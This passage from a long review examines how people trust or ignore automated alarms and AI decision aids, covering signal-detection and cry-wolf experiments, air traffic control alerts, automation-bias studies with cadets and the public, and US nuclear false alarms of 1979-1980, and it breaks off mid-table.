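The same averages could arise if people weighed the machine's output against their own evidence on some trials and simply deferred to the machine on others. Bartlett and McCarley found that a model in which people settle a fixed share of disagreements by deferring fitted their data as well as one with sluggish thresholds. They preferred the sluggish-threshold model because the deferring model worked only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) returned to the question in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in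 Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, with two experiments in which people judged numerical readings that were harder to tell apart for one group than for another. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which a person chooses at random on each trial between shifting the threshold and deferring outright.

When an alarm is wrong, an operator with a sluggish threshold will still overrule the machine if their own evidence is strong enough, for example if a lookout can see that the aircraft is an airliner. But an operator who is deferring at that moment will accept the alarm whatever the lookout reports. If the mixture model is right, the same person can do either, and even a good estimate of their average behavior won't predict which they will do on a given alarm.

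### The cry-wolf effect

In the dot experiments, 93% of the aid's "orange" judgements were correct. On the quiet border of the earlier example, fewer than 2% of alarms are real, even though the machine there is slightly more accurate than the aid. People who have met many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. This is the cry-wolf effect, for which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) cite Breznitz (1984) in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

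In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues tested how the positive predictive value of a warning, the probability that it is real, affects how quickly people respond. Participants did a tracking task and received bonuses for tracking accurately and responding quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when most warnings were real and usually slowly when few were. In between, the responses split into a fast group and a slow group. According to Manzey and colleagues' account of the results, most responses were still fast when 39% of warnings were real, but most were slow at 25%.

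Getty and colleagues judged these responses to be essentially optimal given the experiment's bonuses and penalties. The cry-wolf effect is therefore not always a mistake, because someone with another job to do is right to give less attention to a warning that is usually false, unless missing a real one would be a disaster. The experiment fixed the penalty for a slow response, but a crew has to judge for itself how serious a slow response would be, and after months of false alarms it may underestimate the danger.

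Bliss and two colleagues, also in 1995, tested whether people respond to alarms at all when 25%, 50% or 75% of them are real. Manzey and colleagues report that most participants responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were real, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75% are real, responding to every alarm is the right decision 75% of the time, but responding to a random 75% of them leads to the right decision only 62.5% of the time. About a tenth of the participants did better by responding to all the alarms when most were real or to none when most were false.

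Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm marked containers as faulty. The alarm always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly marked 40% of the good ones. The experimenters changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to about 80%, which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%. This is like moving a threat detector from a quiet border, where threats are rare, to an active front, where they are common.

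The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. In the second half of the session, students in the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were real responded to almost every alarm, while those in the group where 10% were real responded to only about 16%. Of the 35 students in the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some but not others, and three responded to nearly all.

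In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by inspecting the container. An inspection always showed whether the alarm was true, but it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other paid task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and people checked nearly all alarms even where 90% were false. Checking left less time for the other task, in which participants in the three groups with the most false alarms completed about 60 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

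The groups whose alarms were most often real judged them less accurately. Participants made the right decision after 98% of alarms when only 10% were real, but after only 87% when 90% were real, because they often acted on those alarms without checking. The experiment penalised both errors equally, yet participants accepted a 10% chance of acting on a false alarm much more readily than a 10% chance of ignoring a real one. In a standoff, where most alarms are real, the same habit would lead a crew to act on false alarms without checking them.

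In a third experiment, with 60 students, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment added another simultaneous task, and this heavier workload did affect the result. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2000 study by Bliss and Dunn in which more work strengthened the cry-wolf effect. Whether false alarms lead a crew to ignore real ones therefore seems to depend on whether the crew has the time and means to check. The plant's check was also always correct, whereas a check in an air-defence post may make the same errors as the alarm.

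### Do false alarms also damage trust in silence?

The distinction between compliance and reliance came from an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Students looked for signals in a simulated production line using a yes-or-no warning light. They adjusted partly to how valid the light was, but those with an invalid light kept responding to it until the end of the experiment. The invalid light was hardest to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging.

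In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting when the alarm sounds), and misses should reduce only reliance (assuming there is no threat when it is silent). If that were true, operators would keep trusting the silence of a system set to miss almost nothing, no matter how many false alarms it raised.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that compliance and reliance may not be independent. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures of the gauge but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed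 32 of the 40 failures.

The group with false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm. The group with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures, so the false alarms reduced compliance enough to make people slower than they would have been without the alarm. The group with false alarms was also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 3.03 for people without an aid.

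False alarms also reduced reliance. The gauge was always fine when this group's alarm was silent, so participants could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But they tracked worse during silence than the group with the perfect alarm, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses made people watch the gauge more, but when the alarm sounded, people responded as fast as they did to the perfect one.

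This study was small, with eight people per group, and each faulty machine was wrong on 40% of trials and made only one kind of error. Manzey and colleagues used a machine that made both kinds of error and saw no such spillover in their first experiment. All their participants relied on the machine's silence when it was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many false alarms they had experienced.

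Dixon and colleagues suggested that the asymmetry may arise because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm interrupts people with a sound that they soon find to be wrong, while they may never notice a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Misses and false alarms then lowered trust by similar amounts, but people complied more with the aid that tended to miss and relied more on the aid that tended to raise false alarms.

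That result supports the original theory, in which each error mainly damages its own kind of trust, and it suggests that part of the harm Dixon and colleagues found arose because false alarms are conspicuous. But the comparison was between two faulty aids, so false alarms may still have done some damage to reliance. False alarms and misses also differ in how conspicuous they are in real air defence. A crew hears every false alarm, whereas a missed reconnaissance drone may leave no trace and a missile that gets through is the most conspicuous error.

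### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from around the time of 497 such alerts at five control facilities. The researchers determined whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed its path afterwards, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

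Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert went off.

These findings differ less from the laboratory results than they seem to. More than half of these alerts were real, a higher share than the one at which Getty and colleagues' participants slowed down. Controllers can also check the aircraft on their own screens, and Manzey and colleagues' students stopped ignoring alarms once they could check them. The early responses suggest that controllers worked mainly from their own view of the traffic and used the alert as a backup. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who depend on an alarm for their first notice of a threat, as missile-warning crews do. A comparison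 of five facilities could also easily miss a modest effect.

Other studies report a higher share of unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't be used to test whether controllers ignore real alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace, where experts classified 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months as false. A military warning post may well face a similar proportion of false alerts, so the reassuring result from facilities where half the alerts were real can't be assumed to hold there.

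### Differences between people

Averages also hide large differences between individuals. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people search drone photographs of 100 sites for a human figure while doing a tracking task, with only one task visible at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at each site, and participants then rated their trust in it from 0 to 1.

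Chung and Yang modelled each person's trust as α/(α + β), where α grows by a fixed amount each time the detector is right and β grows by another fixed amount each time it is wrong. They sorted people into three groups by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. Ninety-one were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and followed the detector's record as the model predicts. Twenty-five were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. The other fourteen were "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict. For the average disbeliever, one error by the detector counted about 15 times as much as one success, while for the Bayesian group the two counted about the same.

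The Bayesian group followed the detector without looking at the photographs on 42% of trials, while the disbelievers did so on 18%. The disbelievers checked more often but did not score significantly better at finding threats, and their tracking was clearly worse. If air-defence crews vary this much, they could respond very differently to the same alarm depending on who is on shift.

These people are difficult to identify in advance. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from personality and attitude questionnaires with 70% accuracy. Always guessing "Bayesian" would also have been right for 70% of the 130 participants, but would never have identified a disbeliever.

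Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, cites a review by Wickens and Dixon which found that people do worse with an aid that is right less than 70% of the time than with no aid. Chung and Yang's experiment bears on this common rule of thumb because it set the detector's accuracy at five levels from 62% to 70% without changing its hit rate or false-alarm rate. Accuracy rose only because they raised the share of sites with a threat from 10% to 50%. Over that range, the share of alarms that were real rose from 18% to 67%, a far bigger change for the person deciding whether to respond. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far people should trust an alarm.

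### Rare threats

People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. This can happen even if their sensitivity stays the same, because the best threshold for reporting a threat rises as threats become rarer. An ideal observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad catches 84% of threats when half of all events are threats, 62% when 1 in 5 is, and less than 1% when 1 in 1,000 is. Swanson suggests that airport screeners may raise their thresholds in this way, while fear of punishment for missing a weapon pushes them to lower their thresholds. Real people adjust their thresholds less than an ideal observer would, so their detection rate should fall less, but they should also raise more false alarms.

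Detection also tends to get worse during long watches. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to the few that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and people detected fewer of them as time went on. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that such a decline could come from lower sensitivity or from a higher threshold for reporting a target, and that many of the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to tell which. The distinction matters to a commander because an order to report anything doubtful could lower the threshold, but only rest or a replacement is likely to help a tired observer who can no longer tell targets from non-targets.

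An automated aid should only partly correct this problem. Alarms lower the observer's threshold and the absence of an alarm raises it, so the observer should find more of the threats that the machine detects but even fewer of those it misses.

The best evidence here on how people use an aid when targets are rare is indirect, because Manzey and colleagues did not set out to study that question. When only about 5% of containers were faulty, people who had no way to check the alarms ignored most of them, so the aid did little to help them find faults. People who had a quick and perfect check investigated nearly every alarm and caught almost all the faults it marked. But the alarm missed a fifth of the faulty containers, and this group was also the most likely to pass a container without checking it when the light was green. The aid helped people find the faults it marked but made them less likely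 to look for the ones it missed. Bartlett and McCarley's results can't show whether the same happens with rare targets, since half of their images were orange. Even the 5% fault rate in Manzey and colleagues' study is high compared with the rate of real attacks at most warning posts.

### From hundreds of trials to one decision

Unlike a crew in a crisis, the students in these experiments could learn how accurate the machine was, received feedback, and were in no danger. They still fell well short of the ideal in combining the machine's evidence with their own, and people who know less about the machine are unlikely to do better. The experiments are also good at isolating causes. Because Manzey and colleagues kept the alarm itself the same, they could show that giving people a way to check alarms nearly removes the cry-wolf effect. Researchers cannot isolate a cause this way from incident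 records.

These studies provide much weaker evidence about the size of the effects in a crisis. Participants lost a few points or cents for an error, and both kinds of error usually carried the same penalty. For a battery commander, the losses are enormous and differ between the two kinds of error, and no one has measured whether thresholds are as sluggish under those conditions.

The experiments also leave out the first response, which matters most in a crisis. Bartlett and McCarley excluded the practice trials from their analysis. Manzey and colleagues gave participants 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer for each mistake, and then showed them the alarm's exact error rates before the trials that counted. This is sensible when the aim is to measure settled behaviour, but a crew may face its first alarm of a real war with no practice on real attacks. Swanson cites research in which people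 at first expected an automated aid to outperform them, even after hearing that it was imperfect, and could keep that belief until they saw it fail. The average over a few hundred trials does not describe a crew new to its machine, which might follow the alarm too readily, or a crew that has sat through two years of false alarms, which might dismiss it.

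## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and the public on military tasks

Unlike most of the alarm studies, experiments on military tasks tend to ask participants for only about a dozen decisions and not to tell them how accurate the machine is. This is closer to the situation of a crew with a new threat classifier. Some experiments also recruit soldiers or future officers.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

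Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. On most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described some of these advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing, but both kinds were right on a random half of the rounds.

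People changed 23% of their answers after seeing advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so they switched at most 46% of the time when the adviser disagreed.

How often people changed their answers after advice from the AI varied with how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and experience of using AI into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed 20% of their answers, and that this share rose to a peak of 25% before falling to 16% at the top of the index. They liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

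The evidence for the last step is thin because about three quarters of the scores lay in the bottom third of the scale, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily automation bias, since the AI was right half the time. A better measure is the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. The advice was random, so the improvement must have come from their own view of the aircraft, perhaps because they deferred to the AI mainly when they were unsure.

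Most participants also did little better than guessing, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft when guessing would give 2.5. Someone with almost no evidence of their own should defer to any adviser who does better than chance. A participant who believed the AI had passed extensive testing therefore had good reason to defer to it every time. By that standard, the public trusted the AI too little, even though its advice turned out to be worthless.

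### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 trainee army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they counted how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the AI recommended. They counted only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

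The cadets did this 20 times and the public 143 times. The error rate depends on which rounds go into the denominator:

| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with advice from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds where the AI was wrong (predicted by a regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds where the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

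The top row includes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. The regression leaves those rounds out, so its figures are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. But in the remaining rounds, some people had already chosen the wrong answer and had no right answer to abandon. The bottom row removes them by assuming that first answers were right as often as they were during practice, 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. The gap between the two groups is widest in this row because the cadets started with more right answers and abandoned fewer of them.

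Even a 10% rate isn't clearly a bias, because nobody told the cadets how accurate the AI was. Under the two-threshold model, an ideal observer who is right 77% of the time without help would abandon about 12% of their correct answers if they believed the AI was right 60% of the time, and about 70% if they believed it was right 90% of the time. The cadets behaved as if the AI were only slightly better than chance. This fits their stated opinions, since slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

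Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them readier to take good advice. But the 45% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in only about half of those, so the figure would mean that people rejected about nine tenths of the correct advice they received. The cadets are unlikely to have done so if most of their first answers were already right. The count probably includes people who kept a right answer that the AI had agreed with, which would make it weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

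The clearest result concerns how the advisers were described, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had a record of extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The matched public hardly responded to the testing record. (The paper gives two sets of rates for changed answers, one about twice the other, so the ratio is more dependable than the levels.) A commander would want officers to give more weight to a well-tested classifier, provided its testing record is accurate. In this experiment, well-tested and poorly tested advisers were equally accurate, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding the record.

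The experiment didn't test training, although Defense One (2026) reported it under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Every cadet receives the academy's teaching on AI, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with. The cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random, and they were more often male than the public and much better at telling the aircraft apart, so they needed advice less. The public had also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT and its rivals were widely used. The regression adjusts for skill, but only crudely, because skill was measured in just five practice rounds. It also gives some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after accounting for whether they were cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that training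 "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

Another limitation is that the results cover acting on a wrong output but not failing to act because no alarm came. When the adviser gave advice, it always named a side, and participants couldn't revise their answer on rounds without advice.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes more vivid. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then had them play the operator of an armed drone. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian.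 A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The 135 people in the first experiment reversed 58% of the identifications that the robot disputed, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment reversed 67%. They almost never reversed an answer that the robot agreed with. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box still persuaded people 65% of the time.

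Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot deserved no trust because it answered at random. But the participants never learned whether it was right. They reversed about as many answers as an ideal observer with their accuracy would have if that observer believed the robot was right 75% of the time in the first experiment and 69% in the second, so they treated a machine of unknown quality as slightly better than themselves. They had little chance to discover their mistake in twelve trials, since a robot that was right 75% of the time would have disagreed with them about five times, and the random one did so about six times. The West Point cadets started with a much lower opinion of their adviser, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to show why.

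In both experiments, people were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so an alarm from the robot influenced them less than an all-clear did. That makes sense when a false alarm kills children and a miss does the player very little harm. A missile crew may face the opposite situation, because a miss could kill the crew, and it might then accept an alarm more readily.

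### When more civilians would die

Israeli soldiers who used a more realistic system were warier of the AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of an AI targeting aid in real use for two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially when collateral damage would be high. More detailed information removed the difference. The experiments found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study.

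Comparing AI with human sources can't show whether people trust the AI too much, because participants may approve too many strikes from both. A lower approval rate for the AI's targets isn't necessarily algorithm aversion either, since the AI's recommendations may have been worse than the officers'. The result does show that people demanded more from the AI as the harm from a wrong strike grew. This wariness usually means holding fire in a targeting cell, but the same wariness towards an alarm in an air-defence post could let a missile through.

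Senior American officers also gave great weight to civilian deaths. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems that varied at random in features such as precision, degree of autonomy and number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, while going from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered it by 0.31. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones.

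One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no accountable human. Most alarms can be false even at about that accuracy. The classifier in the earlier example was right 95% of the time, but 98% of its alarms on the quiet border were false. When the officers rated each system, they knew how many people it had killed, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. Lushenko measured stated trust rather than decisions, and notes that the survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

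Stated trust can differ from behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, people with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who took its advice gave reasons of their own. But people can give their own reasons for a decision that advice has changed, so these accounts don't show how much the robot influenced them.

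### Time pressure and command

People in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from the AI and 4.1 after advice from a human. The difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones. Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit on the decision itself.

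In theory, even an ideal operator should rely more on the machine under time pressure, because haste leaves the operator with poorer evidence. Greater deference under time pressure is therefore not necessarily a bias, although it lets more of the machine's errors through. A short deadline also prevents a crew from consulting a second source, but neither experiment tested this effect, because participants had no second source to consult.

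*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulation that resembled a crisis more closely. At a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, groups that included strategic analysts and former military advisers played the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third kept these and added AI warnings about points where bias might enter the decision. The simulation's decision-support tools gave threat warnings and predictions with probabilities attached.

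When the AI's output matched what a group expected, the group tended to treat it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output didn't match, groups were more likely to set it aside than to explore it. Few groups identified moments when players would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it.

This pattern is partly reasonable, since a single contrary output shouldn't make people abandon a view they have strong evidence for. But it should make them somewhat less confident. If leaders who fear an attack count every alarm and discard every reassuring result, further outputs can only make them more certain that an attack is coming, whatever the overall evidence shows. One participant thought reassuring results could be dangerous too, because a low predicted probability of war might tempt leaders to take greater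 risks.

The workshop can't show how common any of this is. Pogrebna and Paul give no counts, every group played the rounds in the same order, and much of their account describes what participants thought real leaders would do.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' results as initial evidence that training can reduce automation bias. A sceptic could object that a 12-minute survey for course credit leaves out most of what makes a crisis hard, including a superior who wants an answer and colleagues who have already agreed on one. The workshop participants described this kind of pressure, saying that people who spoke confidently gained authority and that objecting became harder once a group had settled on a view. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that an organisation could cause harm by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator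 was biased.

These surveys don't measure the effect of command pressure, which could make people defer to machines or make them hold on to their first fear, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct data from its own combat system in 1988. For now, the main evidence for training is that some cadets adjusted their trust in a machine when they were told about its testing record. To find out whether training teaches officers to do this, and whether they would still do it in a command post, researchers would need to assign officers to training at random and then test them in crews, under a commander and with a deadline.

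### A moved threshold or added information

When people change their answer after a machine's advice, they may have lowered their threshold for calling something a threat, or they may have added the machine's judgement to their own evidence. Counting changed answers can't show which happened, because the two are mathematically the same for a single decision. Lowering the threshold by 1.47 after an alarm leads to the same choice as keeping the threshold and adding 1.47 to the evidence.

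Advice that only adds information about one aircraft should have no influence after that aircraft, but advice that changes how much evidence a person demands should also affect later cases where the machine gives no advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes such a carry-over in a task that was not military. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended them to ambiguous cases. The paper suggests that they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. Similarly, an operator who spent weeks with a classifier that raised too many alarms might stay too ready to see threats after someone switched it off.

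The military experiments didn't test for a shift in threshold. Their main results also combine changes towards "enemy" with changes towards "friendly", which would hide such a shift.

Holbrook and colleagues' confidence ratings show that people weighed the robot's advice against their own evidence rather than always deferring to it. In the first experiment, those who kept their original answers when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in them at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed their answers. People were also more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong.

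People's confidence also rose by about 16 percentage points when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. A commander who sees a hostile label and hears that the operator is confident could count the label twice, because the label itself may have raised the operator's confidence.

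## False alarms in nuclear warning and the debate over adding AI

Several false alarms have come close to convincing officers that a nuclear attack had begun, a belief that no experiment can produce. Declassified American memos record what the screens showed and what people did, sometimes to the minute. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rest mainly on interviews, memoirs and press reports, so their details are less certain.

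### The two-sensor rule

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the American system for the Senate after it failed twice in June 1980. The system's infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and its ground radars later tracked the missile, a combination engineers call dual phenomenology. Officers looked for both signs before believing in an attack, because something that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon looks nothing like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, so it would be unlikely to fool both kinds of sensor.

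Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 harmless events. If their errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm reduces false alarms to 1 in 10,000 harmless events, but also reduces detection to about 90% of attacks. A single fault that triggers false alarms in both on 1 in 1,000 harmless events would make joint false alarms about 11 times as common.

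Applying the rule also takes time. An intercontinental missile's flight lasts about 30 minutes, and radars detect it several minutes after satellites do. Missiles from submarines can arrive much sooner. Hart and Goldwater describe the second sensor as a cross-check on ambiguous data, and the bomber force took its first precautions without waiting for that check.

Agreement between sensors shows that a missile exists, but not that it is part of an attack. On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Two perfect sensors would have agreed that these missiles were real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers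 closed the alarm five minutes after convening a conference, once they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

### Thousands of alerts and no attack

When the system detected something, duty officers at four command posts discussed it by telephone in a missile display conference. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre and its back-up. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

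| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

By the first half of 1980, the officers were discussing about 12 routine events a day and a possible threat every two or three days. (The 43 to 255 conferences a year that Barrett and colleagues reported appear to include only the possible threats.) None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. Since nobody attacked in those 18 months, even a flawless system would have had no true alarms, so this result doesn't show how well the actual system would have detected a real attack.

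The counts also leave out false warnings that computers and communications equipment could produce by themselves. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. The routine conferences all followed a physical event or a change to the sensors, but two of the four threat assessment conferences came from errors inside the computer system.

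Another of the four incidents shows how a statement of confidence can mislead. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes picking up the telephone and hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. Officers at the Pentagon held back from calling Brzezinski and the defence secretary, partly because no second radar confirmed the track. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. NORAD's confidence in the radar may have been well founded, but a listener could easily have mistaken it for the probability of an attack.

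### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet missile attack entered NORAD's live warning system, and the simulated missiles appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately see that the attack was false (account accompanying Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The National Security Archive counts 1,400 missiles on the screens, and Brown mentions more than 200 from submarines.

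The officers then checked the sensors. Within about a minute, they saw that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. An officer at the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Brown. The decision never reached the president. No nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert, but ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

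Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had meanwhile told Carter that new limits on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. In March 1980, test data entered the system as real twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Both times, officers immediately recognised it as test data because they were watching the tests.

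Historians disagree about how tense the period was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says people were sceptical from the beginning because tension was low. The National Security Archive says relations were already worse than a year earlier, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Both may be right, since relations can be bad without anyone expecting an attack that day.

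### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer, although the evidence for an attack was much weaker. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it from official accounts that conflict in places. All times are early morning, Eastern Time.

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which saw no launches |
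| 2:27 | | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | SAC: display cleared | NORAD reported all clear, and SAC's crews shut down their engines but stayed on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference |
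| 2:49 | | The duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
| 2:57 to 2:58 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |
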